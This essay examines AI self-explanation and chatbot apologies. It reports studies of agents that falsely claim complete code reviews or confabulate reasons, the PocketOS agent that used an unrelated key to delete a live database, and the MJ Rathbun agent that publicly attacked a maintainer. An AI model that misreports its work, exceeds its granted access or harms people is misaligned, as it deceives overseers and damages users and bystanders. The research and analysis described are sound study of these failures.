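Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to describe how they had done it. The files were small enough to fit in each model's context window. The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, even though the test was lenient and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared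 nowhere else. In 409 of the incomplete runs they claimed a complete review, in 213 they didn't mention the gap, and in 152 they admitted it. Counting both the false claims and the omissions, 80.4 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but often didn't mention that its review was incomplete, while Claude Opus 5 either admitted this or claimed to have reviewed everything. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had reviewed everything, so the false claims hid real failures.

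Forgetting can't explain these results, because the evidence of what each agent had and hadn't read was in its own context when it wrote the report. Smyth and colleagues deliberately count a report as an overclaim regardless of intent, so the results don't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found a similar pattern in 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents for their own work. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That isn't a serious fault in itself, since a developer wants a summary. But when an agent departed from the plan it had announced, its report tended to be closer to the plan than its actions were. For example, an agent that said it would run the tests, and then didn't, may leave the impression that it did.

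They also tried to count false claims by having a second language model check claims against the logs, but they abandoned that measure. They checked 99 claims by hand and judged 36 to be supported, while the model marked 66 as supported. Smyth and colleagues also used a model to classify reports, but they specified which files the agent had covered, so the model had less to infer.

### Why a model can give a reason it didn't have

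When the customer types "Why did you say that?", the model continues the text as it would any other. It has trained on many examples of people explaining themselves, so it can produce an explanation that fits the advice. The advice came from a separate, earlier calculation. That calculation may have left traces that the model can use when it produces the explanation, but it can write a fluent one without using them.

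In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) sets out conditions for a genuine self-report. Two are that the report is accurate and that it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it was trained to say. Lindsey also requires that the model doesn't just infer its state from its own earlier words, as the clerk does when she reads the log.

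A self-critical tone proves little, as the October 2026 study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* illustrates. It asked six models to judge writers' ages from their writing, then told each model the true ages and asked it to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user and 68 contained a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", in many cases about its own reasoning. Yet across separate sessions in which it didn't know the writers' ages, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. Because these sessions were separate, an explanation in one couldn't have improved its judgments in another. The study leaves open whether a model would do better if it tried again in the same conversation.

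Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know the cause because they supplied it. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one option. If the model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had evidently caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and often it didn't. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same design with six kinds of hint. One is a claim that a Stanford professor favours the wrong answer, and another is a false statement that the model chose that answer in a previous conversation.

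These tests look at whether a model mentions an influence unprompted. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked directly. They gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without interference, the models included an expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out. The sentence gave either an extreme justification (he was human, and the model hated humans) or a milder one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). The models then left the expected item out of most of their lists, and the researchers asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

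DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the planted reason 5.1 percent of the time when it was extreme and 35.3 percent when it was milder. The rates were 17.9 and 70.9 percent for Qwen3-235B, and 1.0 and 14.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. When the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they made up a respectable one, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. Some replies described the planted text accurately and called it an error, so the text was available to them.

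The researchers found that internal patterns associated with deception were active while the models wrote the false explanations. This suggests an intention to deceive, but such patterns could accompany a falsehood without one. The planted sentences were also unlike anything these models would normally write. Still, a model that thought the sentence wasn't its own could have said so, which would have been more accurate than the explanation about a range of fields.

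### What is left of Monday on Friday

What the pharmacy chatbot can accurately report on Friday depends on what its context window contains. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested this by showing a model ten numbered options and telling it to choose one secretly. When later asked for its choice, the model gave answers spread across all ten. Its state was the same in every run, so it had never made a choice. When the researchers wrote into the context that its secret choice was number 8, the model assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9 percent. So a model can keep a secret that is written in its context, but it can't later retrieve a choice that was never recorded.

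In (a), the reopened conversation, the chatbot can repeat any reason it wrote on Monday, such as "these two are safe together because neither affects the liver". It may also be able to use the internal numbers that came before the advice, which the software rebuilds from the text. The role of chance is harder to recover. If the yes was an unlikely word that happened to come up in sampling, that chance is part of the true explanation, but the transcript shows only the word.

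Lindsey found that some models can use the rebuilt numbers. He asked Claude for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, then filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's processing before the word appeared. Claude was now more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model was therefore using something about its earlier processing, as well as the text, to answer.

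This is evidence of real but narrow access to an earlier step. The same experiment shows that a model can accept words it never chose and then confabulate a reason for them, much as Johansson's participants did. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable. In another of his tests, the best models detected a concept planted in their processing only about 20 percent of the time.

Other work suggests that models recognise their own messages inconsistently even within one conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models whether they, the user or the system had written the previous message. Only seven met the study's standard for recognising their own messages, which was to claim them at least ten percentage points more often than they claimed messages written by others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that trained chat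 models are much more certain of what comes next when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. The models can also say, when asked, whether their reply was written for them, but they do this through a different mechanism that operates only once the question is raised. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models also claim successful work as their own more readily than failed work.

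The customer can make (a) worse by misdescribing what happened. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. The models could still read their original choice and their reasons for it. Nine accepted the false claim no more than 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time. When Wu had the models give their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Three other models became significantly worse, but six stayed nearly perfect, so some models can correct the customer with only a record of their choice. Most gave way when openly pressed to change their minds, with a median rate of 91.4 percent among the thirteen models with clean results. An angry customer may therefore get a different account than a calm one would.

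In (b), the new conversation contains nothing about Monday. The blog AI Weirdness gives examples of what a chatbot may do then. Its author told ChatGPT, in new conversations with no chat history, about bad advice it had supposedly given her. It apologised for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and for recommending a giraffe as chief executive, saying it had put too much weight on his commanding presence. It also admitted to releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park and reported that robotic ducks were leading them away.

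One could object that ChatGPT was only playing along with a joke, so a more ordinary example is better evidence. The author complained that it had told her to plant her radishes too late. It replied that it had given her generic timing better suited to tomatoes and beans, and promised to tailor its advice in future. The explanation is plausible, but ChatGPT had made no such error. A customer given a similar explanation about his two medicines might accept it.

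AI Weirdness concludes that all of a chatbot's explanations and apologies are fictions of this kind. (Whether the words could count as an apology at all is a separate question.) The conclusion is too strong for explanations, since a chatbot that can read Monday's advice can at least describe it correctly. In (b) the chatbot can't read the advice, and the most accurate thing it could say is that it has no record of the conversation.

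In (c), the chatbot can repeat any reasons in the pasted transcript. But the transcript arrives as part of the customer's message, so the chatbot, unlike Lindsey's models, has no earlier step of its own to check. It is roughly like the colleague who reads the log, except that it can better guess what Monday's chatbot would have done because it has the same weights.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

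According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the software when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the digital key it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

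Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it hadn't checked this or read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them, pointed out that nobody had asked, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this as an admission "on the record, in writing".

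Some of what the agent wrote is easy to check. Crane and Railway have both published the command. The session log would show whether the agent had opened the documentation and whether anyone had told it to delete anything. But the agent could have learned all this by reading the log, as could any other model or Crane himself, so its admission adds little evidence on these points.

The claim that it had guessed is different, because it is about the agent's reasons. Perhaps the model represented the volume as part of the test environment when it sent the command. Or it may have looked back at a disastrous command and supplied the usual explanation, that somebody assumed it was safe. The best evidence either way would be what the agent wrote before the deletion, but Crane quotes none of it. If the agent had written "this volume belongs to staging, so deleting it is safe" a moment earlier, that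 would have recorded the mistaken assumption.

The confession is also less complete than its tone suggests. The text Crane quotes doesn't mention the key, although using a key from an unrelated file was arguably as serious as the guess. The rule the agent quotes is about commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command. The agent sensibly reasoned that the deletion was far worse than the rule's examples, but its phrase "every principle" expresses contrition and shouldn't be read as a finding.

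People outside the conversation established most of the rest. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the command was authenticated, so the system carried it out as it would have for any customer's script. Railway's website delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route the agent used had no delay. Other customers faced the same danger. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion by this route is immediate and permanent.

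Crane and Railway disagree about the key. Crane says Railway's keys couldn't be limited to particular tasks or environments, so each one gave access to everything. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, including some restricted to one project, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this key allowed far more than the job required. Each also has a reason to stress the other's mistakes.

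Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. He was wrong through no fault of his own, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab reports that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. In Chandler's report (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a Railway spokeswoman says that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already dealing with the request.

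Railway's notice *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the company has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route. Tom's Hardware read Railway's explanation as admitting some of the blame. The agent couldn't have told Crane about the offsite backups or the support engineer, because its context didn't contain that information. If he had relied on the agent's confession to learn what went wrong, he would have concluded that the agent should have been more careful. He would have overlooked the unlimited key and the missing delay, which a company can fix.

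Abdelwahab contrasts the agent with a human who runs a command and "knows why they're running it", which seems too generous to humans given the stockings study. But an engineer who had deleted the volume could at least tell Crane whether she had noticed which environment the volume belonged to, and people usually answer that sort of question fairly accurately.

### Training models to confess

Developers have tried to make such accounts more honest. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for training a model to write a separate confession after its main answer. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests. The method is promising for problems like those Smyth and colleagues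 found, where the agent only had to describe its own log correctly.

Training a model to confess helps less with the reasons for what it did. Trainers can reward a confession for being true only when they can check it, and checking whether an agent opened a file is much easier than checking why it didn't. A model could learn to identify misconduct in a transcript very well without gaining any better access to what caused the misconduct.

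*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a removable addition to the model, which is switched off while the model does its main work so that the honesty training doesn't change how the model performs its tasks. This also separates the part that reports from the part that did the work, so the report is more like a colleague's account after reading the log than a confession. That may not matter to someone who only wants the facts.

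### Testing an explanation

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges a model's explanation by whether it predicts what the model would do if the prompt were different, a test nobody can run on the clerk. One example uses code that produces random numbers between 2 and 11. The model Gemma said the range was 2 to 9, and made a mistake of this kind in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two of its inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so Gemma had evidently relied on the names. An apology for careless arithmetic would have sounded reasonable but given the wrong cause.

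The pharmacy chatbot's developer could do the same. If the chatbot says on Friday that it confused two similar drug names, the developer can rerun Monday's question with one name replaced by an equivalent that doesn't resemble the other. If the chatbot no longer says yes, the explanation gains support. If it still says yes, the similarity probably wasn't the cause. Even if the chatbot's account turns out to be false, it is useful because it gives the developer something to test.

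It is unsettled whether a model's suggestions about its own behaviour deserve more weight than an outsider's. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both improved, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted the behaviour just as well. They found no sign that a model had private information about itself. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when a model's behaviour drifted during training, its descriptions of that behaviour followed the drift, even though its training examples hadn't changed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at identifying what would change their own decisions. It also found that some prompts made the explanations look more convincing while making them less faithful.

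On present evidence, then, the customer should treat the chatbot's explanation like a well-informed colleague's guess. In (a) and (c), he can also rely on it for what is in the transcript, because he can check that himself. And he can ask the chatbot what it thinks of the advice now, since its answer is direct evidence of its current view.

For the rest, he needs records that the chatbot can't supply, including the original exchange as the company stored it, the standing instructions the software gave the model, anything the model looked up, and the exact version of the model. The version matters most for explaining why the chatbot gave the advice, because the developer has to rerun the question on the same weights. If the company has deleted those weights by Friday, it can still prove what the chatbot said on Monday, but it may never find out why.

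## What an apology does, and whether a chatbot can make one

Even if the company reran Monday's question and told the customer why the chatbot said yes, he might still want someone to say sorry. According to *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023), a clerk who apologises admits that she gave the advice, that it was wrong, and that she is responsible for it. Denials, justifications and excuses each leave out one of these admissions.

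The word "sorry" doesn't by itself show that she is admitting any of this. "I'm sorry you've been ill" expresses sympathy, and anyone in the queue could say it. "I'm sorry if I wasn't clear" hints that the fault lay in how the customer understood her. The philosopher Nick Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, complains that some researchers count every such "sorry" as an apology, even condolences for a dead grandmother. (He is not the Angela Smith who wrote about answerability.)

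### The elements of a full apology

Nick Smith's *I Was Wrong* (2008) describes the "categorical apology", the weightiest kind one person can give another. His *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies in Criminal Contexts* (2017) compares the change it indicates in a person to religious repentance. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises his account as twelve elements, which we can sort by whether they concern the past deed, a present attitude or future conduct.

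| Looks to | Element | What the clerk would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Past deed | Acknowledge the facts | Say what she told him and about which medicines |
| Past deed | Accept responsibility | Say that the mistake was hers |
| Past deed | Have the standing to accept blame | Be the one who gave the advice, not her colleague |
| Past deed | Acknowledge each harm | Mention his illness, and not only the wasted trip |
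| Past deed | Identify the principles she broke | Say that she owed him a proper check |
| Present attitude | Share those principles with him | Believe this herself |
| Present attitude | Recognise him as a moral agent | Treat him as someone she has to answer to |
| Present attitude | Regret it unconditionally | Not add "if you were upset" |
| Present attitude | Address him | Tell him, and not just her manager |
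| Present attitude | Have the right intentions | Not merely say what her manager told her to say |
| Present attitude | Have appropriate emotions | Feel sorrow, guilt and sympathy |
| Future conduct | Commit to reform and redress | Check in future, and make good the harm |

The sorting is rough, since the clerk accepts responsibility on Friday for what she did on Monday. Only one element concerns the future, but it is demanding. Nick Smith expects the wrongdoer to "reform and forbear from reoffending over her lifetime" and to prove it by resisting temptations to do the same again. Nobody can know on Friday whether the clerk will do that, so part of her apology's worth depends on how she acts the next time a queue forms.

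Few apologies meet this standard, and Nick Smith doesn't think they have to. He uses the list as a benchmark and rejects the yes-or-no question of whether something "is" an apology. A recorded apology for the delay, played to a caller on hold, acknowledges one fact to the right person and does little else. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology.

The law also discourages fuller apologies. Smith reports that some malpractice insurers will void the policy of a doctor who gives an injured patient too many details, and that the American Medical Association once warned doctors that anything they said could be held against them. A person who is sorry may therefore say less than one who isn't. A chatbot has no insurance policy to lose, so its readiness to admit fault is weak evidence of remorse.

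### Withdrawing a claim

These elements describe a good apology without explaining why words from the clerk should change anything for the customer. Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, approaches this through forgiveness. She points out that a pill that removed a victim's resentment wouldn't make him forgive anyone. To forgive, he has to change his mind about something, and yet he must go on believing three things:

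- The act was a serious wrong.
- The wrongdoer is someone from whom people can expect better.
- He ought not to be wronged.

If the customer gives up any of these, he may stop being angry, but he hasn't forgiven the clerk. He could tell himself that everybody misreads labels, which would make the wrong trivial. He could decide that one can't expect much of shop staff, which would lower the clerk's standing, or that he has no right to complain because he is careless too, which would lower his own. The puzzle is what else he could change his mind about in order to forgive her.

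Hieronymi's answer depends on seeing resentment as a protest. A past wrong that nobody has repudiated still implies that the victim may be treated this way, and his resentment is a protest against that claim. When the wrongdoer sincerely apologises, she withdraws the claim. He can then stop protesting while still believing that the act was wrong, that she should have known better and that he deserved better. Magnus and colleagues quote Hieronymi as adding that by accepting the apology he "ratifies, or makes real" her change of heart.

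On this view only the wrongdoer can apologise, because only she can withdraw what she claimed. If a newspaper prints a false story, a rival can refute it and a court can condemn it, but only the newspaper can retract it. Similarly, the clerk's colleague can tell the customer that he deserved more care, and her manager can discipline her. Both would help him, and Hieronymi counts punishment and condemnation among the ways of marking a deed as wrong. But while the clerk stands by what she did, her colleague and manager are only contradicting her. This is a reason for Nick Smith's requirement that the person apologising have the standing to do so.

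The account fits insults and betrayals better than mistakes. If the clerk only glanced at the boxes because she cared more about the queue than about the customer's safety, she made a claim about how much he mattered when she said "yes", and she can withdraw that claim by apologizing. If she read both labels with ordinary care and mistook one name for another, she made no such claim, so she has less to withdraw, though she should still say sorry.

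If the chatbot's reply expressed no attitude towards the customer, it made no claim about how he may be treated, and the chatbot has only the advice to take back. But the company may have made such a claim if it let an unreliable system answer questions about medicines because checking the answers would have cost too much. In that case the company has to withdraw the claim, and a "sorry" from the chatbot can't do that for it, just as the colleague's couldn't.

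### The case against chatbot apologies

Magnus and colleagues give several examples of how easily chatbots apologise. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that its answer "the other day" had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and that his trust was important to it, though the conversation contained no earlier answer. Another user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, and Gemini confessed to a "subconscious bias".

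Such replies clearly fall short of a categorical apology, since nothing suggests that sorrow or guilt produced them. Magnus and colleagues want a stronger conclusion, that chatbots can't offer anything more than rote apologies. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Apologising requires beliefs and intentions, which chatbots lack.
2. To apologise is to perform an act, not just to report a fact, so it also requires the agency and the social standing to perform it.
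3. It requires thinking of oneself in the first person.
4. We can't rescue chatbot apologies by treating them as a useful pretence.
5. It requires moral agency, including the ability to make plans, sustain relationships and deliberately change one's conduct.

The premise about beliefs is the most disputed. Magnus and colleagues cite Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states that are at least somewhat like beliefs. They are doubtful about this themselves, but they don't rest their case on it, and they argue that apology would be harder for chatbots than assertion even if Williams and Bayne were right. (Whether chatbots perform speech acts at all matters even more for promises.)

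They are right that an apology needs standing, just as a spectator who shouts "out" hasn't ruled the batter out, because only an umpire can. But standing to apologise comes from the speaker's relation to the deed, and a speaker could have it without any special kind of mind. The need for standing is therefore the strongest objection when a chatbot apologises in a new conversation, where it may be apologising for another instance's words. The objection is weaker in a reopened conversation, where the instance that most directly produced the advice is still replying.

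To support the premise about the first person, Magnus and colleagues point out that someone who hears another person say "I am angry" doesn't conclude that he is angry himself. They think chatbots write "I" only because their training text is full of it. The evidence for this is mixed. Fraile Navarro's assistant mistook its own persona for a third party once the software stopped supplying the description, which supports their view. But Lindsey's models used traces of their own earlier processing to decide whether a word was theirs, and copying other people's pronouns wouldn't explain that. Someone can also work out from very little that she is the author of something, as the forgetful clerk does from the initials in the log. But when the clerk realises that the entry is hers, she will probably be embarrassed, take more care and want to ring the customer. It is much less clear that anything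 similar happens when a chatbot identifies itself as the author.

The point about pretence answers the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who suggests that users pretend that chatbots assert things. This pretence can be useful, just as people can use Orion's belt to point out part of the sky without believing in a hunter. A user who treats a chatbot's sentence as testimony may learn something about the world. Magnus and colleagues argue that he learns nothing from a pretend apology, because he can only pretend that the chatbot has certain attitudes. But they allow that a chatbot's apologies would carry information if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Present chatbots often do this badly. ChatGPT, for example, apologised for gardening advice it had never given. Developers could measure this fault and reduce it without giving the chatbot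 remorse.

Moral agency is the most serious obstacle to a chatbot apologising. Magnus and colleagues point out that chatbots lack memory between conversations, and that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision. A person who apologised at every complaint, whether or not he had done anything wrong, might be polite, but his apologies wouldn't repair much.

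We can test how much of this depends on memory by imagining that the clerk has a condition like Mr Thompson's and will forget Friday by Saturday. She reads the log, is appalled and tells the customer so. By Nick Smith's standard her apology is incomplete because she can't commit to reforming, although a sign taped to the counter might help by reminding her. On Hieronymi's account the apology seems to succeed, because a retraction still stands after its author forgets it, as a newspaper's correction does after the editor dies.

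But if the clerk waves the next customer through with the same careless glance, it is hard to say that she has withdrawn anything. A chatbot may be doing the same when it apologises, because its retraction changes nothing in other conversations, where other instances may still be giving the same advice. This seems a better reason than the lack of memory for agreeing that chatbots today offer little more than rote apologies, though it depends on how companies deploy them. If an admission in one conversation reliably led to a correction in all the others, anyone who still held this view would have to rely on the more disputed premises about belief and the first person.

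### Apology as a set of functions

Engineers who study apologies usually ask what an apology does and whether a machine could do it too. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews such research, mainly from 2020 to 2023, and identifies three functions. An apology comforts the victim, restores the offender's social and moral standing, and gives the victim information about what happened and what to expect.

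They break apologies down into twelve components and illustrate them with a waiter called Taylor, who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at his phone. Taylor says sorry, admits that he was careless, names the damage, explains about the phone, calls his behaviour irresponsible, expresses regret, promises to put the phone away, offers a new book and asks for forgiveness. He also listens to the customer, shows concern for her, and then replaces the book and puts the phone away.

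Much of this overlaps with Nick Smith's list, but Harland and colleagues describe how people deliver apologies. They focus on what they call realignment. If the customer expects sound advice on medicines and the chatbot doesn't give it, the chatbot can start giving better advice or the customer can lower his expectations. A chatbot that says, "I'm unreliable on drug interactions, so ask a pharmacist", is lowering his expectations, which may protect him better than an expression of grief would.

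Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, draw on earlier work to name four abilities that a system needs for an effective apology:

- *Detecting the offence.* The pharmacy chatbot mostly relies on the customer to tell it that something went wrong.
- *Attributing fault.* It has to distinguish its own error from a misprinted leaflet or a customer who took the wrong dose. A chatbot that apologises for whatever a user complains about isn't attributing fault at all.
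- *Explaining the cause.* It can quote Monday's advice if it has the text, but its account of why it gave the advice may be a confabulation.
- *Adapting.* It can avoid the mistake for the rest of the conversation. Someone at the company has to change the model or the software before other customers benefit.

A chatbot on its own therefore performs these functions unevenly. A company that logs complaints, investigates them and corrects the model could perform all four, with the chatbot talking to the customer.

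The evidence that such apologies work is also mixed. Harland and colleagues cite an early study in which apologising made a robot likeable again but only partly restored people's opinion of its intelligence. That reaction is sensible, since a robot can be polite and still make mistakes.

The functional approach explains why a company might want its chatbot to do these things, but doing them isn't always apologising. When a carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes, it identifies the fault, explains the danger and repairs the car. An owner whose brakes failed could receive all of this and still truthfully say that nobody had apologised to him. Hieronymi's account explains what he is missing, because he can't learn from the repair whether the company now thinks it was wrong to sell him the car.

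### What users prefer

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz helped write *Who's Sorry Now*, so the paper combines scepticism about chatbot apologies with a study of how people receive them. The researchers recruited 195 people online and analysed the responses of 162, after excluding a pilot group and people who failed attention checks or gave poor answers.

Participants read conversations in which a chatbot made one of three mistakes with a fictional user called Alice. One was suggesting nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams. She asked whether it would have said that to a boy. The others were citing an article that didn't exist and getting the time of her booking wrong because of a time zone.

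Participants then chose between two of three possible replies. In the rote reply, the apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory reply added a cause, such as biases in the training data, and the empathic one acknowledged the effect on Alice, such as wasted research time. Every reply ended with the same successful correction, and Alice thanked the chatbot for it. Each participant made nine choices, one for each pairing of replies for each mistake.

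Overall, participants preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. The order was the same for the wrong booking time. But for the career advice, they preferred the empathic apology to both others, and the explanatory apology did not do significantly better than the rote one. Some thought blaming the training data was an excuse. For the invented article, none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

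In about half of the comments in favour of explanatory apologies, participants said it was good to have an explanation. In 61 percent of the comments in favour of rote apologies, they praised the brevity. Some participants found the empathic replies grovelling or fake. Participants who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, so people can like warm words from a machine without thinking that anyone means them.

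These preferences don't show that any of the apologies was genuine, and the researchers don't claim that they do. They also don't show that people want chatbots to apologise, because every option contained "I'm sorry" and nobody could choose a plain correction or an explanation without an apology. Nor did the experiment test whether the explanations were true. The researchers wrote them, and a participant who liked the one about the time zone had no way to check it. A chatbot trained to please such users might learn to give satisfying explanations whatever had caused the error, and these would mislead users most when they most needed an accurate account.

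Alice's problems were also small and easily fixed. The pharmacy customer has been ill for days, and no reply can undo that. An explanation that satisfies someone whose dinner is at six might infuriate someone whose doctor has just told him he nearly ended up in hospital.

### Whether machines should apologise

Kureha argues that it might be wrong to provide these apologies even if users like them. Someone who apologises accepts responsibility, but present robots can't be responsible for what they do. A robot's apology therefore encourages people to blame the robot and draws attention away from its developers and operators, who may then feel less pressure to fix the problem. A user may also trust a promise of improvement that nobody intends to keep. When Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, posted hate speech in 2016, Microsoft apologised, and Kureha thinks this was right because the company had failed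 to test the chatbot adequately against abuse.

Kureha doubts the reply that people treat a robot's apology like a film, responding to it without believing it. In psychological studies, people resist the idea that robots have feelings but are more willing to credit them with self-control and moral understanding, the capacities that go with responsibility. Even if people regard a robot's apology as fiction, it might affect how they behave.

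The apology experiment gives his opponents some support. On a seven-point scale, participants rated chatbots' control over their actions and responsibility for them at an average of 2.53, and many explained that chatbots were only programs or that the humans behind them were in charge. But these were considered answers to a questionnaire, and people may react differently during a conversation.

Kureha thinks it is sometimes acceptable for robots to apologise. Erica, a Japanese android, says she is sorry when she fails to hear someone, and nobody has done anything serious that her apology could conceal. Humans also apologise for things that aren't their fault, and some agencies in Japan will send someone to apologise on a client's behalf. Kureha judges a robot's apology by how badly the people behind the robot have behaved and how much its audience will blame the robot. Young children, for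 example, may not be able to tell that it is only a machine.

By this test, the pharmacy chatbot shouldn't be the only one to apologise if the company released it without checking its advice on medicines. But it would be odd for it to show no concern when a customer says he has been ill. Saying "I'm sorry to hear that" expresses sympathy without taking responsibility away from anyone.

In January 2026, a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to write an apology for having produced sexualised images of children, and it did. Several news outlets reported the apology as though xAI had issued it. Ars Technica pointed out that another user had asked Grok for a defiant non-apology and had got that too. Since users could get either response by asking for it, the apology was not evidence of what the company thought, but readers could easily have supposed that someone at xAI had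 accepted responsibility.

### The agent that apologised to a maintainer

A harder case arose in February 2026, when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun apologised to Scott Shambaugh, whom it had publicly attacked. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended with its own accounts and stored notes. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and he describes the events in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and later posts on his blog. The agent submitted a change to matplotlib's code, and he closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and attributing his decision to prejudice and insecurity.

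Soon afterwards, it said in another post that it had crossed a line and that its response had been personal and unfair. It promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to comment only on the work.

Days later, in an anonymous statement, the agent's operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied having told the agent to attack Shambaugh or having read the post before it appeared. On hearing about the bad reaction, the operator had told the agent to act more professionally. The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies.

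The agent's apology addresses the past deed fairly well by Nick Smith's standard. It states the main facts, accepts responsibility in words and acknowledges that maintainers may set rules for their own projects. It is weaker on the harm, because it expresses regret for a breach of manners without going through the accusations. A reader who had believed them wouldn't learn which were unfounded. Anyone who had read the record could have written most of the apology, as with the PocketOS agent's confession.

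It is less clear whether the agent had the standing to apologise. Because the operator switched models, the weights that produced the apology may not have been the ones that produced the attack. The persona persisted, along with its notes and accounts. The right party apologised if the persona was responsible for the attack, but if the weights were responsible, one model may have apologised for what another did.

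The apology's wording expresses the right attitudes, since it is unconditional and treats Shambaugh as someone who deserved better. The apology also reached him. But if the operator's message about professionalism came first, the agent may just have been following an instruction, and Nick Smith's account of apology excludes people who are only saying what someone told them to say. Nothing on the public record shows that the agent felt anything.

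The agent was better able to reform than the pharmacy chatbot, because it could keep a resolution in its stored notes for later sessions. But the operator had given it a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Unless someone changed that file, every new session would begin with the same instructions. The operator also left the agent running for several days after the attack.

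The operator, by contrast, certainly had something to apologise for, having released the agent and failed to supervise it. But in the statement, the operator apologised to Shambaugh only *if* the experiment had harmed him, which is a standard way to avoid admitting that it had. Because the operator remained anonymous, nobody could check whether their behaviour improved afterwards.

Hieronymi's account helps to separate what the agent and its operator could each withdraw. The attack publicly portrayed Shambaugh as prejudiced and insecure, and a retraction under the same name, in the same place, helps correct that whether or not anybody was sorry. But the operator's conduct also implied that it is acceptable to let a machine deal with strangers and not check what it publishes about them, and the agent couldn't withdraw that claim on the operator's behalf.

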